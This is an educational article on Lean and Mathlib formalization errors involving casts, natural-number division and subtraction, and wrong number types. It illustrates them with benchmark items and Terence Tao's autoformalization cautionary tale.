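| `Nat.floor`, written `⌊x⌋₊` | ℝ | ℕ | the greatest natural number ≤ x, or 0 if x is negative |

Two similar functions can give different answers. According to the Lean Language Reference, `Int.toNat` converts every negative number to 0, so −3 becomes 0, while `Int.natAbs` gives 3. For x = −2.5, `⌊x⌋` is −3 but `⌊x⌋₊` is 0, although the notations differ only by a subscript plus sign.

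`Int.toNat` can also bring back an error that the author had avoided. Suppose someone subtracts on ℤ to prevent truncation, then converts the result to ℕ because a later function takes a natural number. `Int.toNat (↑a - ↑b)` is 0 whenever `a` is less than `b`, as is `a - b` on ℕ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list conversion between ℤ and ℕ as a Lean-specific encoding fault, in the same group as truncated subtraction and division by zero.

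Casting a natural number such as 2 to ℝ and then taking the floor returns the original number, but taking the floor of a real number and then casting the result back to ℝ can lose information. For example, `↑⌊x⌋₊` is 2 when x is 2.5, and its type, ℝ, doesn't show that the fractional part was dropped.

Moving a cast across a square root means changing the function as well as the type. `Real.sqrt` is the ordinary square root, extended to give 0 on negative numbers. Mathlib has a lemma that `Nat.sqrt` is the floor of the real square root, so the two agree only on perfect squares. For `n = 10`, `↑(Nat.sqrt n)` is 3, while `Real.sqrt ↑n` is about 3.16.

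A filler value can also hide a misplaced cast. `Real.sqrt ↑(a - b)` and `Real.sqrt (↑a - ↑b)` are equal for all natural numbers `a` and `b`. When `a` is smaller than `b`, the first is √0 because the subtraction truncates to 0, and the second is 0 because `Real.sqrt` returns 0 for negative numbers. With 1 added under each root, the two expressions can differ. For `a = 2` and `b = 5`, `Real.sqrt (↑(a - b) + 1)` is 1, while `Real.sqrt (↑a - ↑b + 1)` is the root of −2, which is 0 in Lean.

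### What norm_cast and push_cast do

Tactics are commands that transform the current goal or one of the hypotheses in a proof. Mathlib has two main tactics for casts. `norm_cast` moves casts outward and removes them where possible, while `push_cast` moves them inward, toward the variables. In an example from the Mathlib manual's section on coercions, `a` and `b` are integers, and `norm_cast` turns the hypothesis `↑a + ↑b < (10 : ℚ)` into `a + b < 10`, an inequality between integers. `push_cast` turns `↑(a + b) = 10` into `↑a + ↑b = 10`.

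Both tactics rewrite expressions with lemmas such as `Nat.cast_add` and `Nat.cast_sub`, and can use a lemma only when its conditions hold. In *norm_cast not behaving as expected*, Commelin (2019) had an integer identity with natural variables that contained the term `↑((x * y + 1) * k)` after a minus sign. `norm_cast` gathered the casts around each product but stopped at the subtractions. Morrison explained that the tactic won't turn `↑x - ↑y` into `↑(x - y)`, because this requires y ≤ x. The casts had to be on the individual variables before `ring`, the tactic for algebraic identities, could finish the proof. Commelin then suggested adding `push_cast` as a separate tactic.

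Some tactics can use a proof of the required condition, supplied by the user, when changing number types. The tactic `zify` moves a statement from ℕ to ℤ. Given a proof that `b ≤ a`, it turns `a - b < c` into `↑a - ↑b < ↑c`, with ordinary integer subtraction. Similarly, `qify` moves statements to ℚ and can turn the division in `a / b = c` into ordinary division, given a proof that `b` divides `a`. In the other direction, `lift` replaces an integer variable with a natural number variable. Unlike `Int.toNat`, it requires a proof that the integer is not negative.

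These tactics make it easy to move a correctly placed cast, but they can't correct a misplaced one. Take the probability example as a theorem to prove:

```lean
theorem both_favourable :
    (↑(Nat.choose 4 2 / Nat.choose 10 2) : ℝ) = 2 / 15 := by sorry
```

The left side is 0. To reach the intended fraction, `push_cast` would have to replace `↑(6 / 45)` with `↑6 / ↑45`, and the lemma for this step requires 45 to divide 6. A tactic that ignored this condition would let Lean prove that 0 = 2/15. Bailey's attempt failed in the same way. With real division in the goal, the claim was 2/3 = 0, which the calculation tactic `norm_num` reduced to `False`.

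Wang and colleagues make the general point that "no tactic can repair a statement that is already wrong". A tactic works on the statement it receives, and each step has to preserve the connection to that statement, including its casts. The same applies to a misplaced cast in a hypothesis, which a prover can use only with the value Lean gives it. Someone has to edit the theorem itself, in this case by moving the cast inside the division:

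```lean
theorem both_favourable :
    (Nat.choose 4 2 : ℝ) / Nat.choose 10 2 = 2 / 15 := by sorry
```

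## When does division silently round down?

In the probability example, an arrow in front of the bracket marked the cast, but division can also round down in a line with no arrow. Lean uses ordinary division only if the operator tree around the `/` contains a rational or real leaf, or if the whole tree has a rational or real expected type. Otherwise it divides whole numbers, which requires no cast, so no arrow appears to show the rounding.

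The table gives an example of each place where this tends to happen. All variables are natural numbers except `x`, which is real, and `Finset.Icc 1 3` is the set of numbers from 1 to 3.

| Place | Written | Intended value | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of numerals | `3/4 * n` for n = 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Ratio of variables | `a / b` for 7 and 2 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Exponent | `x ^ (3/2)` for x = 4 | 8 | 4 |
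| Sum | `∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 3, 1 / k` | 11/6 | 1 |
| Set description | least n with `n / 9 > 1 / 2` | 5 | 9 |
| Helper definition | `def mean (a b : ℕ) := (a + b) / 2` for 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

In *Documenting lean pitfalls*, Voss (2025) asked the Lean forum for comments on a list of common mistakes. One reader suggested separating mathematical mistakes from those caused by the language. Voss answered that integer division belongs in both groups. The rounding is a mathematical convention, but type inference determines whether it applies.

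### Fractions of bare numerals

If nothing else in the expression tree fixes a type, Lean evaluates every fraction between 0 and 1 as 0. So `1/2 = 1/3` is true, and `1/2 + 1/2 = 1` is false.

The order of the factors matters too. If a problem asks for three quarters of a class of `n` students, `3/4 * n` gives 0 for every class, because Lean works from left to right and rounds `3/4` down to 0. `n * 3/4` is (n · 3)/4, which is 75 for a class of 100. This version is correct when 4 divides n and slightly too small otherwise, giving 7 instead of 7.5 for 10 students. An author who tests it only on a class of 100 won't notice the error.

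### Ratios of natural variables

Counting problems often give a ratio. Here a class has 50 students, and the ratio of boys to girls is 3 to 2:

```lean
(b g : ℕ) (h₁ : b + g = 50) (h₂ : b / g = 3 / 2)
```

The intended solution is 30 boys and 20 girls. In Lean, 3/2 is 1, so the second hypothesis only requires that `g` fits into `b` exactly once. Nine pairs satisfy both hypotheses, from 25 boys and 25 girls to 33 boys and 17 girls, so a theorem that concludes `b = 30` is false. Writing the ratio as `2 * b = 3 * g` avoids division and leaves only the intended pair.

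Some formulas survive because the division happens to be exact. A forum user, jakub (2024), in *How to do 1 + 1 = 2*, was proving by induction that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 and needed this step for a natural number `n`:

```lean
n * (n + 1) / 2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1) * (n + 1 + 1) / 2
```

Riccardo Brasca called the statement "a mess" because the final `/ 2` is not the division that jakub had in mind. The statement is still true because each product being halved is even, but Brasca pointed out that a proof has to use this fact. The rational version can be proved with two tactics, `field_simp` and `ring`. Brasca's proof of the natural version first shows that 2 divides both products, then moves the statement to ℚ and finishes with the same two tactics.

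jakub asked whether the rational version didn't already settle the matter. It doesn't, as Brasca explained, because the two kinds of division can give different values. The two versions are different theorems. A benchmark problem with this kind of division can therefore be true and still give a prover a different task, in this case one that includes an argument about even numbers.

Brasca advised making the first `n` rational. In the summation formula, Lean then casts the sum on the other side as a single leaf, which is harmless because that sum contains only additions.

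### An exponent in the prime number theorem project

Lean elaborates an exponent separately from its base, so `x ^ (1/2)` is `x ^ 0`, which is always 1. Similarly, `x ^ (3/2)` is `x ^ 1`, or just `x`. The second error is harder to notice because the expression still grows with `x`.

In January 2026 an exponent of 3/2 went wrong in Prime Number Theorem And ..., a collaborative project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results. One part of the project concerns Lₙ, the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n. A number is highly abundant if the sum of its divisors is larger than that of every smaller positive integer. The project's plan, set out in Prime Number Theorem And ...'s *Tertiary explicit estimates*, is to prove that Lₙ is not highly abundant once n reaches 89,693². The argument needs six primes that satisfy a certain inequality: p₁, p₂ and p₃ just above √n,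 and q₁, q₂ and q₃ just below n. One lemma bounds a factor of that inequality:

1 − 4p₁p₂p₃/(q₁q₂q₃) ≥ 1 − 4(1 + 1/log³√n)¹²/n^(3/2)

The exponent comes from the sizes of the primes. The product of the three smaller primes is about n^(3/2) and the product of the three larger ones is about n³, so their ratio is about 1/n^(3/2).

The mathematician Terence Tao used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to translate the lemma from LaTeX into Lean. According to the forum thread *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* (Tao, 2026), he posted the lemma on 9 January as item 510 on the project's task list. Thirty minutes later, Alex Kontorovich reported that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, had solved it. Tao approved the proof, item 520, 23 minutes after that. In between, the participants discussed whether to shorten AI-generated proofs and how to label them, but nobody in the exchange questioned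 the statement.

Tao described the error the next day in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026). The formal statement used natural-number division in several places where the lemma needed real division, so Lean evaluated n^(3/2) as n^1. Tao approved a correction, item 533, which repaired the statement and removed AlphaProof's proof. A new task, item 534, was to prove the intended inequality.

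Tao doesn't list the other places, but the effect of the exponent alone is easy to work out. The flawed lemma had n in the last denominator:

1 − 4p₁p₂p₃/(q₁q₂q₃) ≥ 1 − 4(1 + 1/log³√n)¹²/n

Since n is smaller than n^(3/2), the right-hand side now subtracts a larger amount, which makes the lower bound weaker and easier to prove. The operator tree also explains why the exponent could be rounded down. The logarithm is real, so if the inequality is a single expression, the large fractions in it use real division, but the logarithm does not affect the 3/2.

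Tao blamed himself for not reviewing Copilot's version carefully enough, and explained that it had typechecked and "looked" right. Lean's display would not have helped, because it shows natural and real exponents the same way. Kyle Miller mentions in jakub's thread that the setting `pp.numericTypes` makes Lean print the type of each numeral.

Tao's larger concern was that a person formalizing the lemma might notice that it was suspiciously easy or oddly stated, while an AI tool might not. This concern applies mainly to errors that make a statement easier to prove. On the day Tao posted the lemma, Aristotle, another prover, refuted a different statement in the project with a counterexample, and the participants knew at once that something was wrong. AlphaProof's success gave them no such warning. An easy proof can still alert people who look at it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how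 Aristotle solved a weaker version of Paul Erdős's problem 124 than he had intended, and how the trivial proof exposed the mistake.

Tao expected the project to find the error when someone tried to use the lemma. The numbers in Prime Number Theorem And ... support this. With ε = 1/n, the last part of the argument has to show that a product of several factors is at least about 1 + 3.01ε. The lemma supplies one of these factors. In its intended form, it lowers the coefficient of ε by only about 0.00004, because √n is at least 89,693, and the product is about 1 + 3.37ε. With n in place of n^(3/2), it would lower the coefficient by about 4.03, leaving 1 − 0.67ε, and the person combining the lemmas would have been unable to finish the proof.

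Tao called the episode "only a minor speedbump" and still considered the tools a net benefit. He thought the error would correct itself as long as the project stated its final theorems correctly. A benchmark problem lacks this safeguard because it is itself a final theorem and nobody builds on it.

### A correctly typed exponent that still fails

Writing `(3/2 : ℝ)` repairs Tao's exponent, since n is positive. With a base that can be negative, the same repair can uncover a second problem. miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, has an example. It asks for r³ + 1/r³, given a real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. If u is the cube root of r, then

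1. u³ + 1/u³ = 3³ − 3 · 3 = 18, so r + 1/r = 18
2. r³ + 1/r³ = 18³ − 3 · 18 = 5778

In essentials, the formal statement is:

```lean
theorem cube_root (r : ℝ)
    (h : r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) + 1 / r ^ (1/3 : ℝ) = 3) :
    r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778 := by sorry
```

The statement is false even though the exponent has the right type, because Mathlib's power function for real exponents does not give the real cube root of a negative base. For x < 0, Mathlib defines x^y as the real part of a complex power, which equals |x|^y · cos(πy). When y = 1/3, the cosine is 1/2, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1 in Lean, not −2.

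This lets a negative `r` satisfy the hypothesis. Let u = (3 + √5)/2, which is about 2.618 and satisfies u + 1/u = 3. Take r = −8u³, or about −143.6. The cube root of |r| is 2u, and Lean evaluates `r ^ (1/3 : ℝ)` to half of that, which is u, so the hypothesis holds. But r³ + 1/r³ is negative, so it can't be 5778. On paper, a negative r has a negative cube root, so the left-hand side of the equation would be negative and the hypothesis would fail. The formal statement needs the assumption `0 < r`.

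Without the ascription, the statement would be vacuously true. The exponent `(1/3)` would be 0, both powers would be 1, and the hypothesis would become 1 + 1 = 3. Any conclusion follows from a false hypothesis, including that the answer is 5778. Correcting only the exponent would make the theorem false.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) identifies 16 formal statements in miniF2F that are unprovable, for reasons that include missing brackets and the wrong Mathlib function. Missing brackets can also change a fractional power. Lean applies `^` before `/`, so `x ^ 1/2` is half of `x`, even when every number is real.

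### Divisions inside sums and products

Lean treats a finite sum as a single leaf of the expression, so a real number outside the sum doesn't affect the divisions inside it. Sums of unit fractions are common in competitions, and almost all their terms round down to 0. The sum of `1 / k` for k from 1 to n is 1 for every positive n, because only the first term is nonzero. The product of `1 + 1 / k` over the same range should be n + 1, but in Lean it is 2, because every factor after the first is 1.

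The rounding can also affect both sides of an equation in the same way. Here is a standard exercise, with `n` natural:

```lean
∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, 1 / (k * (k + 1)) = n / (n + 1)
```

On paper, each term equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel, and the total is 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1). In Lean, every term on the left is 0 because its denominator is at least 2. The right-hand side is also 0, because n is smaller than n + 1. The statement therefore reduces to 0 = 0, which can be proved without the cancellation the exercise is about.

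An author who notices only the fraction on the right might change it to `(n : ℝ) / (n + 1)`. The sum is still 0, but the right-hand side is now positive for every positive `n`, so the statement becomes false. Putting the ascription inside the sum instead, as in `(1 : ℝ) / (k * (k + 1))`, fixes both sides, because the sum then has type ℝ and Lean casts the `n` on the right to match.

### The smallest n with n/9 > 1/2

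The inequality 1/2 < n/9 comes from a problem labelled omni_theorem_2926, one of those in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues. The correct answer is 5. Mathlib has a predicate for claims about a smallest number, `IsLeast`, which states that a number belongs to a set and that no member of the set is smaller. With it, the faulty version looks like this:

```lean
IsLeast {n : ℕ | n / 9 > 1 / 2} 5
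```

This is false because, with natural-number division, 5 is not in the set and the least member is 9. Lean would accept a proof if the last number in the line were 9.

The table shows what several versions of the condition do.

| Type of n | Condition | Least n |
|---|---|---|
| ℕ or ℤ | `n / 9 > 1 / 2` | 9 |
| ℕ | `↑(n / 9) > (1 / 2 : ℝ)` | 9 |
| ℝ | `n / 9 > 1 / 2` | none |
| ℕ | `(n : ℝ) / 9 > 1 / 2` | 5 |
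| ℕ | `2 * n > 9` | 5 |

In the second row, the cast comes after the division, so the result is the same wrong answer. Declaring `n` as a real number fixes the division but leaves the question without an answer, because the condition then holds for every real number above 4.5, and there is no least such number. The last row avoids division by multiplying out both denominators.

Some divisions inside set descriptions are safe. In `{x : ℝ | ∃ k : ℕ, x = k / 2}`, the division is in the same equation as the real number `x`, so Lean converts `k` to a real number before dividing, and the set contains 1/2, 3/2 and so on, as intended.

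### Definitions that hide the division

A formalization sometimes defines a function first and uses it in the theorem later. The definition of `mean` in the first table doesn't give a return type. Lean infers ℕ from the body, and the mean of 1 and 2 is 1. A later theorem might contain this claim:

```lean
(mean 1 2 : ℝ) = 3 / 2
```

The only division in the line, on the right, is correct. The claim is false because `mean` rounds down before Lean casts its result. Declaring the return type of `mean` as ℝ gives its body an expected type of ℝ, so the value becomes 1.5.

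Competition problems more often introduce a function as a variable and describe it in a hypothesis. The type of its values then decides which division the hypothesis uses. Take a sequence that starts at 1 and halves at each step:

```lean
(a : ℕ → ℕ) (h₀ : a 0 = 1) (h₁ : ∀ n, a (n + 1) = a n / 2)
```

The terms are 1, 0, 0 and so on. If the first line of types were `ℕ → ℝ`, they would be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Neither hypothesis would look different, so a reader who checks only the equations can't tell which sequence the problem is about.

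## What goes wrong when a problem is stated over the wrong numbers?

A variable's number type determines which values the variable can take and which subtraction, division or divisibility relation Lean uses in an expression. A wrong type can therefore change the variable's range, the meaning of the operations, or both.

| The problem concerns | The author writes | Change in range | Change in meaning |
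|---|---|---|---|
| integers | ℕ | loses the negatives | subtraction |
| positive integers | ℕ | gains 0 | subtraction |
| integers | ℝ | gains fractions and irrationals | division, remainders, divisibility, parity, primes |
| reals | the nonnegative reals | loses the negatives | subtraction |
| reals | ℕ or ℤ | loses fractions and irrationals | division, and on ℕ also subtraction |

The last row leads to floor division, and the other rows cause different trouble.

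### A wrong range with unchanged operations

Addition, multiplication and powers with natural exponents give the same results in all the number types, so an equation that uses only these operations can go wrong only through the values its variables are allowed to take.

One miniF2F problem, which Ospanov and colleagues reprint, gives integers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517 and asks for 3x²y². The equation factors as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507, and 507 is 3 · 13². Since 3x² + 1 is a divisor of 507 but not a multiple of 3, it can only be 1, 13 or 169:

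- 1 gives x = 0 and y² = 517, which is not a square
- 13 gives x² = 4 and y² = 49, so 3x²y² = 588
- 169 gives x² = 56, which is not a square

The benchmark correctly declares `x` and `y` as integers. If they were real, x = 0 and y = √517 would satisfy the equation, 3x²y² would be 0, and the theorem would be false.

Declaring x and y as natural numbers would not change the answer here. Only one of the four integer solutions, x = ±2 and y = ±7, would remain, but all four give 588. If the problem had asked for the number of solutions, the answer would have changed from 4 to 1.

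### Naturals in place of integers

Subtraction is usually what makes ℕ dangerous. Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss an olympiad problem that asks for all positive integers k and n such that 7^k − 3^n divides k⁴ + n². The only answer is k = 2 and n = 4. The formal statement, apart from its name, is:

```lean
theorem power_difference (k n : ℕ) :
    k > 0 ∧ n > 0 ∧ 7 ^ k - 3 ^ n ∣ k ^ 4 + n ^ 2 ↔
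      k = 2 ∧ n = 4 := by sorry
```

At the correct answer, k = 2 and n = 4, 7² − 3⁴ is 49 − 81 = −32, and k⁴ + n² is 16 + 16 = 32. Since −32 divides 32, the pair is a solution. On ℕ, however, 49 − 81 is 0, and 0 divides only itself. The left side of the equivalence is then false and the right side is true, so the theorem fails for this pair.

Over ℕ, the correct answer is that no such pairs exist. If 7^k is smaller than 3^n, subtraction over ℕ gives 0, which cannot divide the positive number k⁴ + n². If 7^k is larger, natural and integer subtraction give the same result, so a solution over ℕ would also solve the original problem. But in the original problem's only solution, 7^k is smaller than 3^n.

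The range of `k` and `n` is not at fault, because the statement already requires both to be positive. Declaring them as integers wouldn't help either. Lean would reject `7 ^ k` as an integer power, since a negative exponent would give a fraction. The difference is what needs another type:

```lean
(7 ^ k - 3 ^ n : ℤ) ∣ k ^ 4 + n ^ 2
```

The exponents stay natural, and the subtraction now takes place on ℤ.

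In the olympiad problem, truncation to 0 on the left of a divisibility sign removed a correct solution. On the right, it can add false solutions, because every number divides 0. Suppose a problem asks for the least positive n that leaves remainder 5 on division by 7, and the author writes the condition as `7 ∣ n - 5`. The intended answer is 5, but on ℕ, `1 - 5` is 0, which 7 divides, so the answer to the formal problem is 1.

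#### Two sets that change places

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, present a benchmark of 5,560 Lean problems, many of them from olympiads. Item 5164, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues list among its faults, defines two sets:

- M contains the numbers a² + 1 for positive integers a
- N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5 for positive integers b

The task is to find how M and N are related. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, taking b = a + 2 shows that every member of M is in N. N also contains 1, from b = 2, but M doesn't, so M is a strict subset of N, which Lean writes as `M ⊂ N`.

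The formal version uses naturals throughout:

```lean
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

Lean subtracts before it adds the 5. For b from 1 to 4, b² is at most 4b, so the difference is 0 and the whole expression is 5.

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 on ℤ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 on ℕ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

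M is still {2, 5, 10, 17, …} over ℕ, because its formula has no subtraction. N should be {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, but over ℕ it becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. So the formal N is a strict subset of M, which is the reverse of the claim.

The author added the conditions `0 < a` and `0 < b`, which correct the range but have no effect on the subtraction. The item also passed the benchmark's quality control, although the number 2 is a simple counterexample. According to Yu and colleagues, the quality control included language-model judges, attempts to prove the negation of each statement, and a review by 12 experts at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists.

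Changing `x : ℕ` to `x : ℤ` in both sets fixes the statement, even if `a` and `b` stay natural numbers. Because `x` is then an integer in the equation `x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5`, Lean casts `b` to an integer before subtracting.

Reordering the terms also works, without changing the type. `b^2 + 5 - 4 * b` is correct on ℕ because b² + 5 is always larger than 4b. The same change would repair the quadratic t² − 12t + 180 from the audit, which would become `t^2 + 180 - 12 * t`. Moving the subtracted term across the equals sign, as in `x + 4 * b = b^2 + 5`, is even safer because it leaves no subtraction to check.

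#### Subtractions that are safe

Subtraction on ℕ can be correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a problem about the smallest positive n for which 1! · 2! · … · (n − 1)! is larger than (n!)². The formal statement takes the product from 1 to `n - 1`, with `n` natural, and requires `0 < n`. The subtraction can't truncate because n is at least 1. ℕ also suits factorials, and the answer, 8, is the intended one.

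### Reals in place of integers

To avoid floor division, an author may declare every variable as a real number. This gives ordinary division, but it can spoil other parts of a number theory problem. Mathlib defines divisibility, parity and primality for many algebraic systems, including polynomials, so Lean also accepts them for real numbers, where they are nearly trivial.

| Expression | Mathlib's definition | On ℝ |
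|---|---|---|
| `a ∣ b` | b = a · c for some c | true, unless a is 0 and b isn't |
| `Even x` | x = r + r for some r | always true |
| `Odd x` | x = 2m + 1 for some m | always true |
| `IsCoprime a b` | ua + vb = 1 for some u and v | true, unless a and b are both 0 |
| `Prime x` | x is nonzero, is not a unit, and divides one of the factors whenever it divides a product | always false |
| `a % b` | a − ab/b | 0, or a if b is 0 |

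In the definitions, c, r, m, u and v have the same type as the other numbers. Over ℤ, 3 does not divide 7 because no integer c satisfies 7 = 3c, but over ℝ it does, because c can be 7/3. Every real number is also both even and odd. For example, 7 is even because it equals 3.5 + 3.5, and 8 is odd because it equals 2 · 3.5 + 1.

`Prime (7 : ℝ)` is false because `Prime` requires a number to be nonzero and not a unit. A unit is a number with a multiplicative inverse of the same type. The only units in ℤ are 1 and −1, but every nonzero real number is a unit in ℝ, so no real number meets both conditions.

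The remainder operation `%` also compiles on ℝ, because Mathlib defines a remainder for every field, meaning a number system with ordinary division. Division in a field is exact, so it leaves no remainder. For `(5 : ℝ) % 2`, the formula in the table gives 5 − (5 · 2)/2 = 0. A condition such as `x % 2 = 1`, meant to express that x is odd, is therefore false for every real `x`, while `Odd x` is true for every real `x`.

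A standard exercise shows what this does to a problem. If n² is even, then n is even. Over the integers, the usual proof observes that the square of an odd number is odd. With `n` real, Lean accepts this:

```lean
theorem even_of_even_square (n : ℝ) (h : Even (n ^ 2)) :
    Even n := ⟨n / 2, by ring⟩
```

The proof takes r to be n/2, and the tactic `ring` checks that n/2 + n/2 = n. The proof never uses the hypothesis `h`.

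Even when a variable has the right type, a cast can put part of the statement over the wrong numbers. Suppose `n` is a natural number and the problem requires n/2 to be an odd integer. An author who wants to avoid floor division might write `Odd (n / 2 : ℝ)`, which is true for every `n`, including 8. The natural-number version `Odd (n / 2)` is also wrong, because it is true for 7, whose half rounds down to 3. Adding the condition `2 ∣ n` makes the division exact, so `2 ∣ n ∧ Odd (n / 2)` states the requirement correctly.

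When a problem needs both ordinary division and divisibility, the variable should be an integer or a natural number, with a cast inside each fraction that needs one. `(n : ℝ) / 9` then uses real division, while `3 ∣ n` keeps its usual meaning.

Mathlib's general `Prime` counts −3 as a prime integer, since −3 is not a unit and has the same divisibility properties as 3. Under this definition, the claim that a prime p with p² = 9 must be 3 is true on ℕ but false on ℤ. `Nat.Prime` avoids this because it applies only to natural numbers.

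### Nonnegative reals as a type

Mathlib has a separate type for nonnegative real numbers, `NNReal`, written ℝ≥0. It might seem the natural type for lengths, areas and square roots. Ospanov and colleagues mention that one way miniF2F simplified its problems was to require a proof only for the nonnegative reals instead of all reals.

The benchmark uses the type in a problem named mathd_algebra_31. It asks for x, given that the infinitely nested root √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) equals 9. The answer is 72. The original formal statement describes the nested root as the limit of a sequence `u`:

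```lean
theorem nested_root (x : NNReal) (u : ℕ → NNReal)
    (h₀ : ∀ n, u (n + 1) = NNReal.sqrt (x + u n))
    (h₁ : Filter.Tendsto u Filter.atTop (nhds 9)) :
    9 = NNReal.sqrt (x + 9) := by sorry
```

The hypothesis `h₀` defines each term from the previous one, and `h₁` states that the terms approach 9. In their revision, Ospanov and colleagues make `x` a real number with the hypothesis `0 ≤ x`, let `u` take real values, and change the goal to `x = 72`.

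The new goal matters more than the new types. The old goal was just 9 = √(x + 9), which follows from taking the limit on both sides of `h₀`, so the prover never had to square both sides and find that x = 81 − 9 = 72. The nonnegative type was harmless because the statement contains only addition and square roots, which have the same values in both types when their inputs are nonnegative. The limit argument also works on ℝ without the hypothesis `0 ≤ x`, so the old type didn't save the prover from having to consider a negative solution.

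Stating a problem over ℝ≥0 instead of ℝ can change its meaning. Subtraction on ℝ≥0 truncates to zero, as it does on ℕ, so `x - 5 = 0` holds for every `x` up to 5. Excluding negative numbers can also make a false claim true. For example, x² = 9 implies x = 3 over ℝ≥0, but over ℝ, x could also be −3.

A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how much can be lost. For the side lengths a, b and c of a triangle, it asks for a proof that

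a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

and for the cases of equality. miniF2F correctly declares the sides as real numbers and adds hypotheses that they are positive. Since side lengths can't be negative, an author might have chosen ℝ≥0 instead. The inequality would then need no proof, because every expression of that type is at least 0. The cases of equality would stay the same but become much easier to find. Each negative difference would become 0, so for positive sides the sum would be 0 only if a ≤ b, b ≤ c and c ≤ a, which makes all three sides equal.

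The type is therefore safe when the problem concerns only nonnegative quantities, no subtraction can give a negative result, and the claim to prove is not that something is nonnegative. Otherwise, a real variable with the hypothesis `0 ≤ x` restricts the range without changing how subtraction works.

### Zero among the positive integers

Many competition problems begin "for every positive integer n", and a translator who writes `n : ℕ` adds the case n = 0. How much the extra case matters depends on what the rest of the statement means when n = 0.

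Another FormalMATH item, algebra_56552, concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, … such that for every positive integer n, the terms a_d for the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the formal version doesn't exclude n = 0:

```lean
theorem divisor_sum (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by sorry
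```

The extra case, n = 0, makes the hypothesis `ha` impossible to satisfy. Every positive integer divides 0, but Mathlib's `divisors` has to return a finite set, and for 0 it returns the empty set. The sum over an empty set is 0, while 2⁰ is 1, so `ha` becomes 0 = 1. A prover can derive any conclusion from that without reasoning about the sequence.

The condition `0 < n` has to go in both the hypothesis and the conclusion. If the author adds it only to the conclusion, the hypothesis is still contradictory. If the author adds it only to the hypothesis, the conclusion at n = 0 is that 0 divides `a 0`, so `a 0` must be 0. Nothing in the problem determines `a 0`, so the theorem is false.

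An earlier version of a problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, had a similar fault. It described an infinite periodic word with minimal period N, and required that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0 is a period of every word because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Here too the hypotheses contradicted each other, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a model's proof that exploits the contradiction. Restricting the condition to positive numbers smaller than N fixes the problem.

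In a problem about pairs, allowing 0 can add an unwanted solution. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the task is to find all positive integers x and y for which xy² + y + 7 divides x²y + x + y. The solutions are (11, 1), (49, 1) and the pairs (7t², 7t). The formal statement declares `x` and `y` as naturals and requires both to be positive. Without that requirement, (7, 0) would also satisfy the divisibility, since both expressions would equal 7, but it is not in the list of solutions. ℕ is a good choice here as long as positivity is required, because neither expression contains a subtraction.

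Sometimes the extra value makes no difference to whether the statement is true. Yu and colleagues list as a type error a problem that asks whether there are two different sets A and B, each with at most 2011² positive integers, such that for every x between 0 and 1

|∑ xᵃ − ∑ xᵇ| < (1 − x)²⁰¹¹

where a runs over A and b over B. The formal version allows 0 in the sets. But if two such sets exist with 0 allowed, adding 1 to every member gives sets of positive integers of the same sizes. This multiplies the left side by x, which is less than 1, so the inequality still holds. The two versions are equivalent, although a proof of the formal one might lack this last step.

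Yu and colleagues also object to a definition that applies to 0, but their reason doesn't hold in Lean. The problem calls a positive integer n good if φ(n) + 4τ(n) = n, where φ(n) counts the positive integers up to n that share no factor with n except 1, and τ(n) counts the divisors of n. It asks for the sum of all good integers. They call the definition meaningless at 0 because φ(0) is undefined, but Mathlib defines both φ(0) and τ(0) as 0, so 0 counts as good because 0 + 4 · 0 = 0. The theorem excludes 0 with the condition `0 < n`, though including it wouldn't change the sum. The condition would be necessary if the problem asked how many good integers there are.

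Mathlib has a type of positive natural numbers, ℕ+, which makes positivity conditions unnecessary. Subtraction in ℕ+ can't return 0, so it returns 1 whenever the true difference is 0 or negative. In this type, 7^k − 3^n would be 1 for every pair (k, n) with 7^k smaller than 3^n. Since 1 divides everything, the olympiad problem that has one solution on paper and none over ℕ would have infinitely many.

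## Which of these errors does the type checker reject?

For a real number `x`, Lean accepts `Prime x`, which is false for every real number. It rejects `Nat.Prime x` because `Nat.Prime` takes a natural number and Lean has no automatic cast from ℝ to ℕ.

Lean rejects an arithmetic expression if some part has the wrong type and Lean can't automatically cast it to the right one, or if the operation isn't defined for the type Lean has inferred. Any other expression typechecks, whatever its value.

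### Why casts only go upward

According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean looks for a cast only "where an error would otherwise occur". It has automatic casts from ℕ to ℤ, ℚ and ℝ, but none in the other direction.

In *why doesn't this fail?* (rzeta0, 2024), the forum thread in which a beginner objected to 4/3 = 1, Richard Osborn suggested that Lean automatically round a rational down wherever it needs an integer, and turn a negative integer into 0 wherever it needs a natural number. Eric Wieser answered that such conversions "would be very surprising if inserted implicitly". People can learn to be careful when they see `-` or `/`, but they wouldn't see an implicit conversion.

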